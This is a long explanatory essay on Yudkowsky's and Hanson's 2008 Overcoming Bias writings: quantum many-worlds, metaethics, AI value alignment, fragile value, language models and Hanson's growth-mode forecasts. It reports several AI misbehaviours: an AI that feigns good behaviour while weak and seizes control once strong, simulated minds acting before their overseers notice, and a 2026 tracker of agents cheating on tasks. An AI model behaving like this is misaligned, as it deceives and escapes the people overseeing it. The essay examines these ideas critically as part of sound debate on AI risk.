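# Overcoming Bias in 2008: Yudkowsky's sequences and the AI-Foom debate

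## The blog in 2008 and the quantum physics sequence

Overcoming Bias opened in November 2006 as a group blog about how people come to believe false things and how they might do so less often. Its two principal writers were Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist. Yudkowsky had helped found the Singularity Institute, a small non-profit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In 2008 they used the blog to set out many of the arguments about advanced AI that people still use, and they ended the year openly disagreeing about how suddenly such AI would arrive.

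Hanson and Yudkowsky wanted different things from the blog. Hanson had degrees in physics and the philosophy of science, had worked on AI at Lockheed and NASA, and had made his name designing prediction markets, in which people bet on future events and the prices serve as forecasts. He wanted to study bias itself, asking why honest people go on disagreeing and which institutions might correct them. Yudkowsky thought that AI was the most important problem and that almost nobody could think clearly about it without first learning a good deal about probability, language, evolution and physics. So he wrote posts teaching these subjects, roughly one a day, and planned to turn them into a book. He grouped the posts into series called "sequences", in which each post relies on the ones before it. Some readers found this a strange use of the blog. In the comments on *Configurations and Amplitude*,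 one of the physics posts, a reader asked whether Yudkowsky was writing on the wrong site, and another replied that neither he nor Hanson always stuck closely to bias.

Three terms recur below. A superintelligence is a mind far more capable than any human at nearly every intellectual task. Friendly AI is Yudkowsky's name for an AI whose final goals stay good for humans however powerful it becomes. A brain emulation, which Hanson calls an "em", is a computer model of a particular person's brain, detailed enough to behave as that person would.

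| When | Main body of writing | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| January 2008 | Scattered posts | Certainty, probability, inconsistent choices between gambles |
| February to early March | A Human's Guide to Words | How definitions and categories mislead |
| March to early April | Reductionism | Explaining things by their parts, minds included |
| April to mid-June | Quantum Physics | Many-worlds, and when to believe a theory |
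| Late June to August | Metaethics | What moral words mean |
| September to early October | Coming of Age | Yudkowsky's own early mistakes about AI |
| Mid-November to mid-December | The AI-Foom debate | Whether one AI could outgrow the rest of the world |
| Mid-December into January 2009 | Fun Theory | What would make a good future worth living in |

The LessWrong Wiki lists 392 posts by Yudkowsky for the year, more than one a day, including meetup notices and twenty collections of quotations. Hanson meanwhile posted about economic growth, emulations, and the difference between near and far thinking. In February 2009 Yudkowsky moved his essays to a new community site, LessWrong, and Overcoming Bias became Hanson's personal blog. Bensinger writes in *Original Sequences* that an edited e-book of the essays, *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*, came out in 2015 without some of the originals.

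### One photon, two routes

Nearly sixty of the 392 posts carry the wiki's tag for the quantum physics sequence, including the sequence's index and a few earlier posts it builds on. Yudkowsky wanted to get intelligent non-physicists to the point where they were no longer confused and had only the mathematics left to learn, and he told readers that he was not writing a textbook. His other purpose became clear in mid-May, when he used the physics as a worked example of a question that good reasoning could settle before any experiment did.

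*Configurations and Amplitude* begins the physics with a single photon. In this first, simplified version, a configuration is a state such as "a photon heading toward mirror A". Each configuration has an amplitude, a complex number of the form a + bi, where i is the square root of −1. One can picture the amplitude as an arrow on a flat sheet. Experimenters can find the ratio between the squared lengths (a² + b²) of the arrows at different detectors by sending thousands of photons and counting the clicks, but they cannot measure an arrow directly.

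The photon meets a half-silvered mirror, A, which sends amplitude straight through and off at a right angle. Two full mirrors, B and C, bring the two routes back together at a second half-silvered mirror, D, which has two exits, E and F. Yudkowsky starts the photon with an amplitude of −1. Going straight multiplies the amplitude by 1 and each turn multiplies it by i, so the result depends only on how many turns each route contains.

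| Route | Turns | Amplitude on arrival |
|---|---|---|
| By B to exit E | 3 | −1 × i³ = i |
| By C to exit E | 1 | −1 × i = −i |
| By B to exit F | 2 | −1 × i² = 1 |
| By C to exit F | 2 | −1 × i² = 1 |

At E the two contributions add to 0, and at F they add to 2. The squared lengths are 0 and 4, so every photon comes out at F. Blocking the route from B to D removes one contribution from each exit. The squared lengths become 1 and 1, and the photons that get through split evenly between E and F. A ball that bounced or passed at random could not behave like this, because closing one of its routes could never make it turn up somewhere it had never gone before. Yudkowsky concludes that the amplitude is real on both routes, because it affects the world on both and whatever affects the world is real.

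Yudkowsky's arithmetic leaves out a factor of 1/√2 by which each half-silvered mirror should also shrink the amplitude. Including it would make the total at F come to 1. In 2023 a physicist with a doctorate in computational quantum chemistry rewrote the opening posts as *A new intro to quantum physics, with the math fixed* and showed a case where the omission gives wrong predictions. If a third detector replaces the block, real photons reach it half the time and each of the other two a quarter of the time, but Yudkowsky's rule gives a third to each. One reader defended the original because it explained how a theory of this kind works and had never claimed to be a course. The physicist replied that wrong mathematics misinforms people whatever its purpose. Another commenter objected that ordinary light waves cancel in the same way, so the example does not yet isolate what is peculiar to quantum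 mechanics. Other readers with physics doctorates have thought the slips minor. The slips do not damage the argument about interpretation, with one exception that the 2023 critic noticed. The missing factor governs how amplitudes turn into probabilities, which is where many-worlds is weakest.

### From a sensor to a world

The next example is more distinctively quantum. Two photons hit a half-silvered mirror from opposite sides. They can end up one on each side in two ways, if both turn (i × i = −1) or both go straight (1 × 1 = 1). These two contributions cancel, and experiments confirm that the photons always leave together. But amplitudes only add when two histories end in exactly the same configuration. If each photon carried a hidden label, the two histories would end in different configurations and would not cancel, so the photons must have no such labels. Yudkowsky concluded from this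 that nobody's identity can lie in the particular atoms they contain, and he later applied that conclusion to cryonics, the freezing of the dead in hope of revival. The physics supports the claim about atoms, but it has no bearing on whether a copy of a person's pattern is that person.

If a sensor is placed beside one of the single photon's routes, some particle in the sensor shifts when the photon passes. A full configuration covers every particle, including those in the sensor, so the two histories now end in different configurations. Their amplitudes no longer combine, and photons appear at both exits. Yudkowsky insists in *Distinct Configurations* that this happens even if no one ever reads the sensor, or ever could, so neither knowledge nor consciousness plays a role.

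Decoherence is the same process on a large scale. Air molecules, the detector and the experimenter's own brain all act as sensors. After a measurement, the amplitude sits in separate clumps, one in which the experimenter saw the first detector click and one in which she saw the second, and the clumps no longer noticeably affect each other. Nothing in the Schrödinger equation, the law by which amplitudes change over time, removes either clump. Taken at face value, this leads to the many-worlds interpretation, which the American physicist Hugh Everett proposed in 1957. In this interpretation, the wave function (the whole spread of amplitudes) never collapses, and every outcome occurs in its own branch.

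The older alternative holds that measurement makes all the clumps but one disappear. In "Collapse Postulates" Yudkowsky wrote that such an event would be the only process in quantum mechanics that is not linear, meaning that the parts of a sum no longer evolve independently. It would also be the only truly random process in physics, the only one that sends different starting points to the same result, and the only one that acts faster than light. He thought physicists already had enough reason to reject the idea.

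In "Decoherence is Simple", Yudkowsky answered the usual complaint that many-worlds is extravagant because it posits countless universes. He argued that simplicity depends on the length of the laws, not the number of things that obey them. Astronomers did not make their physics more complicated when they discovered that the faint smudges in their telescopes were galaxies. By this measure, many-worlds is simpler than collapse because it needs only the Schrödinger equation, while collapse adds a rule to it.

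Yudkowsky admitted one gap. Physicists use the Born rule to predict how often each outcome occurs. It sets an outcome's probability equal to the squared length of its amplitude. If all outcomes happen, it is unclear what that probability refers to. Suppose a measurement has two results, with probabilities of 70% and 30%. There are two branches with an observer in each, so counting observers gives 50–50. In "The Born Probabilities" Yudkowsky called this a serious mystery and spoke hopefully of Hanson's "mangled worlds" proposal, which physicists have not taken up. In that proposal, larger branches disrupt the very small ones, and counting the surviving branches gives probabilities close to the Born rule.

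The gap weakens the simplicity argument more than he allowed. An equation that yields every outcome cannot predict what anyone will see without a further rule about which branch an observer should expect to be in, and with what weight. That rule makes the theory longer. Defenders can fairly say that the rival view is no better off. Gibney (2025), in *What does quantum mechanics say about reality?*, also faults the standard view for not explaining why the wave function should predict outcomes. But if both sides have to add the Born rule as a separate assumption, the advantage of many-worlds is smaller than it appears from the equation alone.

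### Science or Bayes

Yudkowsky built all this up in order to ask what a careful person should do when two theories predict the same observations. He put the question in "The Dilemma: Science or Bayes?". Science, as he described it, works by a social rule: propose a theory, derive a new prediction, test it. Where no test can separate two theories the rule gives no verdict, and in practice the older one keeps its place. Bayes' theorem, the formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, does give one. For many-worlds (M), collapse (C) and the evidence (E) it reads:

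P(M|E) / P(C|E) = [P(E|M) / P(E|C)] × [P(M) / P(C)]

If both theories predict the evidence equally well, the first bracket equals 1 and the result depends only on the second, the odds before any evidence. Yudkowsky sets those odds by simplicity, halving a theory's probability for each extra bit needed to state it. A collapse rule that took twenty more bits to state would start about a million to one behind, and evidence that both theories predict equally well would never change those odds. A good reasoner should therefore accept many-worlds now.

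"If Many-Worlds Had Come First" uses an invented history to explain why most physicists had not accepted many-worlds. In this history, physicists have taken decoherence for granted from the start, and one day somebody suggests that all the branches but one vanish, by an unknown mechanism, faster than light, at a moment he cannot specify. His colleagues are appalled. On this account, collapse is respectable because Niels Bohr and Werner Heisenberg came thirty years before Everett. Some people in the field support this part of the case. Critics whom Gibney cites also attribute the standard view's dominance to historical accident, and the physicist Robert Spekkens told her that many of its advocates had never examined it.

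The natural reply is that scientists insist on experiments because clever people reason themselves into false theories all the time, and someone who has just found a neat argument is badly placed to notice. Yudkowsky accepted this description. In "Science Doesn't Trust Your Rationality" he compared the scientific method to libertarians' distrust of attractive government plans. Both come from long experience of fine ideas going wrong, and both will sometimes hold back a person who happens to be right. That is true, but it doesn't help anyone tell whether they themselves are that person. One of his readers found the argument convincing and said this made him suspicious of himself, because it seemed too good to be true that he now understood what brilliant physicists did not.

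### What physicists and philosophers think

In 2025 the journal *Nature* sent a survey to more than 15,000 researchers whose recent papers involved quantum mechanics, also invited attendees of a centenary meeting to take part, and received over 1,100 responses. The percentages below come from Scientific American's *Physicists Can't Agree on What Quantum Mechanics Says about Reality*, a reprint of Gibney's article.

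| Interpretation | What it holds | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Copenhagen | Measurement gives a quantum object definite properties that it lacked before | 36% |
| Epistemic | The wave function describes information, not the world | 17% |
| Many-worlds | All outcomes occur, in separate branches | 15% |
| Bohmian | Particles always have definite positions, and a wave guides them | 7% |
| Spontaneous collapse | The wave function collapses by itself, under a modified equation | 4% |
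| Relational | Quantum states describe only relations between systems | 4% |

An interpretation's popularity doesn't make it correct, but the detailed answers show which respondents Yudkowsky's argument applies to. His list of absurdities applies to people who believe that collapse happens to a real, physical wave, as supporters of spontaneous collapse do. Among those who chose Copenhagen, only 29% regard the wave function as real, while 63% regard it as information about what a measurement will show. His direct targets therefore make up roughly one respondent in seven. Someone like Anton Zeilinger, who shared the 2022 Nobel prize and holds that quantum states exist only in his head, can dismiss the list because he sees collapse as no stranger than learning how a coin landed.

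To answer that view, Yudkowsky needs his earlier premises that whatever affects the world is real and that amplitudes affect it. He argued in "Quantum Non-Realism" that equations that work this well must be describing something. Of all the respondents, 36% agreed that the wave function represents something real, while 47% called it a useful tool and 8% a description of subjective beliefs. This dispute is about what a theory is for, and a preference for short laws does not settle it. The list does not apply to Bohmian mechanics either, because nothing in that theory collapses. The simplicity argument does apply, because the theory keeps the whole wave function and adds particles.

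Philosophers are just as divided. The blog post *What physicists believe about quantum mechanics* cites a survey by David Bourget and David Chalmers in which 24% were agnostic, 22% favoured hidden variables (the family that includes Bohm's theory), 19% many-worlds, 17% collapse and 13% an epistemic view. Many-worlds is now a respectable minority position in both fields, and Yudkowsky was not a crank for holding it. His confidence is harder to defend. He titled one of his June 2008 summaries "And the Winner is... Many-Worlds!", but only 24% of *Nature*'s respondents thought their own favourite interpretation was correct. 58% expect experiments to help settle the question. That is reasonable at least for spontaneous collapse theories, which change the Schrödinger equation and so make different predictions, though no one has yet confirmed any of them.

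### That Alien Message

If existing evidence supports more conclusions than scientists draw from it, a better reasoner would draw more. Yudkowsky's first example was Einstein, who picked general relativity out of an enormous range of possible equations with very little new data. "That Alien Message", from late May, uses a story to extend the idea to machines.

Yudkowsky imagines a world where gene selection has raised the average IQ to 140 and one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein. The stars begin to flicker in a pattern that is plainly a signal. Humanity has years to study each small instalment before the next arrives, and it works out the physics of the place the signal comes from. The humans are living in a simulation, run by beings who are less intelligent than they are and think far more slowly. They learn enough to act in the outer world, and they carry out their plans there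 before the beings notice anything. Yudkowsky says an AI would have the same advantage over us. In a claim that became notorious, he adds that a superintelligence that reasoned by Bayes' theorem and watched an apple fall through a webcam would already be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame.

Yudkowsky's claim is more careful than its reputation. He says that relativity would be under consideration, perhaps behind Newton's theory. It could hardly be ahead, because at the Earth's surface the two theories' predictions differ by about one part in a billion, which no webcam can resolve. The machine would consider relativity because the theory is simple, so the argument about the apple depends on the same starting odds, favoring simpler theories, as the case for many-worlds. The number of possible theories also doubles with every bit of added length, so a real computer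 cannot examine them all, as an ideal reasoner with unlimited computation could.

The story also gives its humans generations to think and further instalments against which to check their guesses, and the webcam supplies neither. There is no comparable further evidence that would distinguish many-worlds from the Copenhagen view. Skill at finding short laws also does not reveal facts that no short law contains, such as how a particular protein behaves in a particular cell or what a particular person will agree to do. A mind that meant to act on the world would need a great many such facts.

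## Morality, AI values and Fun Theory

A mind could learn all such facts and still use them for purposes people would hate. Yudkowsky spent much of the summer of 2008 on this possibility, and in August he turned it into a parable, *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps*.

The creatures in the parable care above all about making correct heaps of pebbles and scattering incorrect ones. They cannot explain what makes a heap correct, but without knowing it they approve of prime numbers. Everyone accepts heaps of 23 and 29. Three thousand years ago a leader named Biko proclaimed a heap of 91 (7 × 13) correct, and his people took centuries to turn against it. Later two countries fought a nuclear war over heaps of 1,957 (19 × 103). The war ended when a philosopher displayed a heap of 103 next to a heap of 19, and even the side that had been building heaps of 1,957 gave way.

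The pebblesorters are now about to build AIs that can improve themselves. A few cynics warn that such an AI might settle on heaps of 8, but most pebblesorters find this too silly to discuss. They argue that smarter creatures have always made better heaps. Their nearest animal relatives manage heaps of 2 or 3 and occasionally an incorrect 9, and fish make none. So they are sure that a mind the size of a planet will see at a glance which heaps are correct. They believe that if Biko had built an AI to make heaps of 91, it would have noticed the mistake and rewritten its own goal.

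They have confused knowing with wanting. A superintelligence would certainly work out that 91 is not prime, and probably that pebblesorters like primes, but neither discovery gives it a reason to build prime heaps. One commenter objected that the builders could tell it to make "correct" heaps and let it find the pattern. This is a good objection, and people raised it again fifteen years later when arguing about language models. But it works only if the builders know how to give a machine that goal, and the pebblesorters have not tried to do so. They are throwing algorithms together and hoping.

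The parable illustrates that a very capable mind could be indifferent to heaps, but it doesn't show how likely such a mind is. It doesn't refute objective morality either, because a machine can ignore facts that don't depend on anyone's opinion, such as whether 91 is prime.

### A fixed question

Yudkowsky sets out the philosophy behind the parable in about two months of posts on metaethics, the study of what moral words mean and what, if anything, makes moral claims true. He starts in *No Universally Compelling Arguments* with the premise that no argument persuades every possible mind. He considers all minds that a programmer could specify in a trillion bits or less. A claim that all of them accept a particular argument has about two to the trillionth power chances to be false. If a mind's circuit outputs +3 volts when it assents to an argument, an engineer could also build a near-copy that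 outputs −3 volts at the same moment. He thinks people who resist this are picturing a ghost inside the machine that reads the code and can refuse it, when there is nothing there but the code.

He applies the premise to science too. Someone who draws four red balls and one white from a barrel may put the chance of another red at 5/7. A mind with odd enough starting beliefs could follow Bayes' theorem just as faithfully and arrive at 2/7. So if morality is doubtful because some possible mind would reject it, everything else is doubtful for the same reason.

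The premise that some conceivable mind would reject an argument doesn't rule out that nearly every mind engineers actually build would accept it. One commenter suggested teaching an AI what humans believe about right and wrong and letting it work out who was correct. Yudkowsky asked what code the AI would run to make that judgement, and where the code would come from. The commenter answered that if we knew, the AI wouldn't be smarter than we are. That is a fair reply, but it gives no reason to expect the code to turn out well.

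The second step concerns the word "right". In *The Meaning of Right*, from late July, Yudkowsky describes a simple machine for saving children. It searches forward from the actions it could take and backward from situations in which the child lives, and forms a plan where the two searches meet. For this machine, "should" would mean "leads to the child living". For a human, he says, the same word stands for an enormous computation that people use all day but nobody can write out. It covers whether everyone survived, whether people are happy, whether they control their own lives, and a great deal more, including the arguments that would change the person's mind.

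Yudkowsky insisted that the word refers to this particular computation, not to whatever the speaker wants. If someone slipped him a pill that made him want to kill people, killing would still be wrong. *Morality as Fixed Computation* explains this with two imaginary calculators. When someone presses the keys 2, + and 3, one computes 2 + 3. The other computes what it will display, so any answer it gives is correct. People resemble the first. An AI with the goal "do what I want" resembles the second, because it can succeed by changing its programmer to want something plentiful, such as iron atoms. A later commenter pointed out that builders could define the goal by what people wanted before the AI was switched on. That seems to close this route, and Yudkowsky was too quick to say that nobody could patch such designs, though the builders would still have to convey those earlier wants to the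 machine accurately.

If Yudkowsky is right, people can be sincerely mistaken about morality, including their own, because they cannot see the whole computation. An AI that runs a different computation would also have no reason to care about ours, however well it understood it.

### Whose morality?

Yudkowsky had written the calculator post because the philosopher Toby Ord had summarised his view as saying that "I should do X" means that I would try to do X if I were fully informed. Yudkowsky rejected this summary, and Ord pressed him with an example. Mary values only her own pleasure, but certain arguments would lead her to value everyone's. Ord asked which of these her "should" refers to. Yudkowsky replied that it includes her responses to arguments, so it refers to everyone's pleasure. This requires some way to decide which influences count as arguments. He accepted new facts and rejected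 drugs, and said that this was itself a moral judgement, made using the values one already has. He also admitted that hearing the same arguments in a different order might leave a person with different values, in which case the standard is less fixed than the post's title suggests.

Other commenters told him that his view was still relativism. They said that whether an act is good by one person's standard may be a fact, but that his account gives no way to rank that standard above another except by the standards themselves. Yudkowsky thought the pill example distinguished his view from relativism, since a relativist would have to say that killing becomes right for the man who swallowed the pill. That answers a crude relativism but not the commenters' point, which he more or less granted when he told readers hoping for a morality that binds all minds that he could not give it back to them.

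Richard Chappell, another philosopher, raised a more awkward problem. If Bob says abortion is wrong and means "by Bob's standard", and Sally denies it and means "by Sally's", they are not disagreeing. Yudkowsky replied in *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement* that Bob may be wrong about what his own standard implies. He may have false beliefs about fetuses, or his verdict may come from a religious upbringing whose influence he now disowns. Yudkowsky also argued that human standards overlap so much that Bob and Sally can usually assume they are discussing the same thing. That assumption fails only with something like a paperclip maximizer, the stock example of an AI with an alien goal. Chappell answered that Bob might be too stubborn for any fact or argument to change his mind. We would still want to call Bob mistaken, but it wasn't clear that Yudkowsky's account allowed this.

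The reply also depends on how alike people are. Yudkowsky argued mostly from evolution that complex mental machinery needs many genes working together, and that sexual reproduction would break it up unless nearly everyone carried them all. This is a reason to expect the same basic emotions everywhere, but it is much weaker evidence that people would agree after a million years of argument. One reader reasonably asked him for data. His warning about AI does not depend on such agreement, because a machine can lack human morality whether or not humans share one.

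### Yudkowsky's own mistake

Yudkowsky had once reasoned like the pebblesorters himself. *No Universally Compelling Arguments* lists people who hoped that a free AI would arrive at virtue by itself, including "Eliezer1996". He told the story of this earlier view that autumn in the Coming of Age posts.

As a teenager, Yudkowsky wanted superintelligence built as soon as possible. He reasoned that if life has a meaning, a superintelligence will discover it and act on it, and if life has none, nothing anyone does matters, so that possibility can be ignored. He distrusted any conclusion that suited human beings, including the idea that human happiness is good. In *Could Anything Be Right?* he recalled thinking in 1999 that morality might require human extinction, and that he would not have opposed it.

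He gave this up in stages. Around 2000, when he helped found the Singularity Institute, he began to plan for the chance that there was no morality out there to find, in which case the AI ought to have something decent to fall back on. Because he regarded this as a backup, he could work on it without admitting that anything was wrong with the main plan. But the work made him ask what exactly the AI would compute, which he had been leaving to the AI to work out. He had assumed that even a mind with no goals would see a duty to think about morality. Now he saw that a truly empty mind would not think at all, because thinking already means running some particular computation.

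"My Naturalistic Awakening" describes how Yudkowsky's view changed decisively when he stopped picturing an AI as a person who weighs reasons and began to picture an optimization process, his term for anything that reliably hits small targets in a large space of possibilities. Natural selection is one such process, and it operates without any regard for whether its results are good. He then saw that his original plan might have killed everyone if he had known how to carry it out. By then he had traced the error to one unexamined assumption, that "what is right" is the same as "what would convince any mind".

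The story is good evidence that an intelligent person can hold the pebblesorters' view for years and defend it well, but it can't show that Yudkowsky's later view is correct, since he had been very sure of the earlier one.

### Smiling faces

An AI that won't find human values by itself has to get them from its builders. In 2001 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed training simple machines to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language, then wiring the result into more powerful machines as their basic emotion. Yudkowsky suggested that such an AI might fill the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard accused him of caring more for drama than for truth, and of confusing reinforcement learning, a general framework in which rewards shape an AI's behaviour, with one kind of neural network. He argued that any machine clever enough to be dangerous would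 be better than we are at distinguishing smiley faces from human smiles.

In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky replied with a story whose source he had never been able to trace. Army researchers trained a neural network on 50 photographs of camouflaged tanks among trees and 50 of trees alone. It then sorted 100 new photographs perfectly, but when the Pentagon tried it, the results were no better than chance. All the tank photographs were from cloudy days and the empty forest ones from sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

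The story rests on a counting argument. A black-and-white image of 256 by 256 pixels has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible images and 2^(2^65,536) ways to sort them into smiles and non-smiles. Any set of examples people could label would fit an astronomical number of these sortings, and which one a learner picks depends on how it generalises. Hibbard dismisses the molecular smiley because he knows it isn't what he wants, but the photographs don't contain that knowledge.

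The plan would fail even with a perfect smile detector. While the AI was weak, it could get smiles only by pleasing people, so it would look well behaved. Once it was strong enough, it could wire human faces into permanent smiles and start copying them.

This last argument has held up better than the counting argument, which would also imply that no network could tell cats from dogs. Networks do that easily, because the rules they learn tend to be close to the ones people had in mind. Yudkowsky saw that everything depended on this tendency, but he was very pessimistic about it. In the same post, he makes fun of the idea that a neural network could learn chess from records of winning and losing games. Networks trained on game records now play chess well.

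### Fun Theory and fragile value

The more complicated human values are, the harder it is to give them to an AI. If we wanted only pleasure, the AI's builder would have just one thing to specify. In Fun Theory, a series he began on 17 December 2008 and finished in late January 2009, Yudkowsky argues at length that we want much more. He asks what would make life worth living once nobody was sick, poor or bound to die.

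His answers conflict with each other, and that is part of his argument. People want difficulty, so a future that made everything easy would spoil something, but they want problems worth solving and not just obstacles. They want novelty that teaches them something. They want to run their own lives, which conflicts with having a benevolent superintelligence always there to run them better. They want bodies, senses and other people to whom they matter. "In Praise of Boredom" treats boredom as a value, though most of us would call it a nuisance. A machine that only maximized some quantity would explore until it had found the best arrangement and then repeat it forever. People would find that future horrible because they get bored, and nothing guarantees that a machine would get bored too.

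Yudkowsky's "Value is Fragile", posted on 29 January 2009, concludes that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals that shape it inherit human values in detail. In his view, if those goals leave out boredom, the same perfect experience repeats forever. If they leave out contact with reality, people spend eternity in pleasant illusions, and if they leave out consciousness, there is nobody to enjoy any of it.

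The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has tried to supply the general argument behind these examples. Two standards may agree closely about ordinary situations, the only ones anybody has tested. But a powerful optimizer searches far outside those situations for whatever scores highest on its own standard, and the two standards may disagree there. Carlsmith doesn't think this proves that every small error is fatal. He cites the AI researcher Katja Grace, who noticed that Yudkowsky's examples are unusual because each one deletes an entire value, whereas giving humour slightly too much weight might do very little harm.

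Carlsmith worries that the fragility argument also applies between people. Some of his friends would be content with bliss on repeat, or with life in an experience machine. If small differences in values ruin everything under enough optimization, then those friends' ideal future is worthless to Yudkowsky, and the ideal futures of much of humanity may be worthless to the rest. If human differences don't ruin the future, somebody needs to explain why an AI that had learned from humans could not also come close enough. Carlsmith suspects that a great many people's ideal futures would be far better than one full of paperclips. Hanson avoids the difficulty by relying on shared law more than on shared values. The fragility argument also assumes that one agent optimizes the whole future unchecked, which Hanson thought unlikely.

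### What language models changed

By 2023 anyone could ask GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, a moral question and usually get a sensible answer. Matthew Barnett argued that year that this should make Yudkowsky and his colleagues more optimistic. He granted that they had never expected a superintelligence to misunderstand people, and he did not say that GPT-4 cared about anyone. But he argued that they had thought it hard both to specify a function that judges outcomes about as well as an ordinary person does and to get an AI to pursue it. He thought a model that gives such judgements on request, in words people can check, goes a long way towards solving the first problem. He cited a 2017 talk in which Yudkowsky's colleague Nate Soares discussed the enchanted broom in Disney's *Fantasia*, which floods a room because it was ordered to fill a cauldron, and called it pretty realistic for a fictional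 AI.

Yudkowsky answered that since 1996 he had never thought a superintelligence would have trouble predicting what humans approve of. He said the complexity of human values mattered because builders must get all of it into the AI's preferences, using methods he thought unreliable even for something simple. One of his allies remarked that "dial a random number and ask whoever answers what is good" is also a short instruction, and it solves nothing. Another participant thought this a poor comparison because a stranger on the telephone is slow and knows nothing about the situation, whereas a language model's grasp of values is already inside the system that makes the decision.

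Barnett has the better argument about the history. In 2008 Yudkowsky said that the real problem was communication, and that solving it required more than learning from examples labelled by humans. Language models have learned many of those boundaries from human text and ratings, and they don't mistake a molecular smiley for a happy person. Yudkowsky did mean more by "good" than the answers an average person gives. He meant what people would conclude about cases nobody has yet imagined, which GPT-4 could not supply. But communication was not the pebblesorters' problem, since their AI could understand them completely and still build heaps of 8.

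In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares base their argument on that second problem. In their view, engineers adjust a modern AI's billions of numbers until its behaviour scores well, without writing its goals, and the resulting drives may match the intended ones only under training conditions. They compare this to evolution, which selected our ancestors for passing on their genes but produced people who enjoy artificial sweeteners and use contraception. They want an international halt to the development of superintelligence.

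The researcher Quintin Pope had already attacked the comparison with evolution in 2023. He argued that people come to love ice cream by eating it and finding it rewarding, so the lesson is to avoid rewarding an AI for things you don't want. Developers can also inspect and retrain a model, which evolution could never do with a brain. Other critics doubt that knowing and caring are so neatly separated in these systems, since training on human ratings uses what a model knows about people to shape what it does. One researcher who shares Yudkowsky's worry says that present models do care about our preferences, but he doubts that a far more powerful system would still care under far more pressure.

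In early December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests, including 25 scenarios that measure how often AI agents cheat on tasks. By Gray Swan's count, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs, followed by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 4.1% and Google's Gemini 4 Neon at 8.0%. Grok 4.7 and another Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, ranked last, at 50.9% and 62.8%. Any of these models can explain what cheating is and why people object to it, so ignorance is a poor explanation for the high figures, and to that extent Yudkowsky's distinction holds up. The low figures are evidence for his critics, because they suggest that developers can bring a model's conduct fairly close to what it knows. No such test can establish why a model behaves well. An AI that wanted only smiles would also have scored well while it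 had to please its programmers to get them.

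## Hanson on growth, brain emulations and near and far thinking

Hanson agreed with Yudkowsky that machine intelligence would be an event of almost unprecedented size, but he doubted that any single machine would get far enough ahead to impose its values on everyone. His reasons came from economic history, and he set them out in June 2008 in *Economics Of The Singularity*, an article for engineers in IEEE Spectrum.

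### Jumps in growth

Hanson divides the past into growth modes, long periods in which the economy, or whatever preceded it, doubled at a roughly steady rate. Over about 2 million years of hunting and gathering, the human population rose from about 10,000 to 4 million. That is between eight and nine doublings, each taking nearly a quarter of a million years. Farming populations doubled every 900 years, and world output under industry doubles about every 15 years. In the table in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, the figure for brains comes from an earlier paper, Hanson (1998).

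| Growth mode | Began (years ago) | What doubled | Doubling time | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 600 million | Size of the largest brains | 34 million years | |
| Hunting | 2 million | Human population | 250,000 years | about 140 times |
| Farming | 10,000 | Population and output | 900 years | about 250 times |
| Industry | 200 | World output | 15 years | 60 times |

If the next jump resembles the last two, growth will speed up by between 60 and 250 times. Dividing a doubling time of 15 years by those numbers gives three months and three weeks, but Hanson's article *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing* predicts a doubling time of a week to a month. He probably started from a different figure. The model he preferred in 1998 treats the industrial revolution as unfinished, with growth still speeding up towards a doubling time of 6.3 years, and the article assumes much the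 same. Dividing 6.3 years by 60 and 250 gives 38 days and 9 days, which is close to the predicted range.

That assumption looks worse now than it did then. World output has grown by roughly 3% a year since 2008, so it takes more than twenty years to double. The same division would now give a doubling time of about one to four months, which would still be an astonishing jump.

Hanson estimated the date of the next jump by counting doublings. Hunting lasted for nine doublings and farming for seven, while industry had already had ten, so the next jump might be overdue. If industry lasted for sixteen doublings, as the growth of brains did, the jump would come around 2075. In a comment reprinted in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), he gave a chance of a quarter to a half that the series would not continue roughly as it had.

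Even that may be too confident. In *All of Brian Holtz's Comments + Replies*, Holtz objects that a later forecast of this kind rests on only two transitions in human history. Ege Erdil, who built the model behind that forecast, replied that nobody is entitled to assume present growth will last forever either, so any forecast needs some model. That is fair, but two cases are still not a good sample. Adding brain size to the data hardly helps, because brain size is not economic output, as Hanson concedes in his 1998 paper.

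Hanson also fitted the same history with a hyperbola, a curve on which growth keeps accelerating instead of settling into a steady rate. His sum of four exponentials missed the data by an average of 1.8%, while the best hyperbola missed by 10% and reached infinity in 2004. This favours Hanson's model, although it also had more adjustable parameters. Yudkowsky thought no growth curve could be trusted past a change in the minds producing the growth. In *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, he complained of "reference class tennis". Hanson grouped the coming of advanced AI with economic transitions, while another writer grouped it with prophecies of a new world, which have always failed.

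Hanson's choice of comparison also shaped his view of how unequal the gains from the next jump would be. In *Outside View of Singularity*, a blog post from the same June, he contrasted the inside view, which imagines how the present case will unfold, with the outside view, which looks at how similar cases turned out. With each new growth mode, the first groups to adopt it had gained a smaller advantage over everyone else. Britain began the industrial revolution but didn't pull far ahead of the rest of Western Europe. Hanson suggested that this was because people had become better at sharing information and more dependent on each other, and because fewer generations now passed in each doubling time. He therefore expected the next jump to cause only moderate inequality, and didn't expect an AI in a basement to take over the world.

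Hanson admitted that the point about generations could fail if their length changed, and minds that can be copied in minutes would change it a great deal. One commenter also attacked the point about information, arguing that neighbours can see how a farm or factory works, but a company can keep an AI's code on its own server.

### The race to copy a brain

Hanson asked what could cause such a jump. Cheaper manufacturing would not be enough, since manufacturing made up less than 10% of the American economy. But wages made up about two-thirds of income in rich countries, so a machine that could replace human mental work would affect almost everything.

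He thought such a machine would most likely be an em. Engineers would scan a brain finely enough to record every part of every neuron, model how each type of part turns incoming signals into outgoing ones, and run the model on a computer. They wouldn't have to understand how the mind works. In "Setting the Stage", from November 2008, he projected from existing trends that this would take two to six decades. He also agreed with most veteran AI researchers that attempts to write the program directly were many decades from success, so he guessed that ems would come first.

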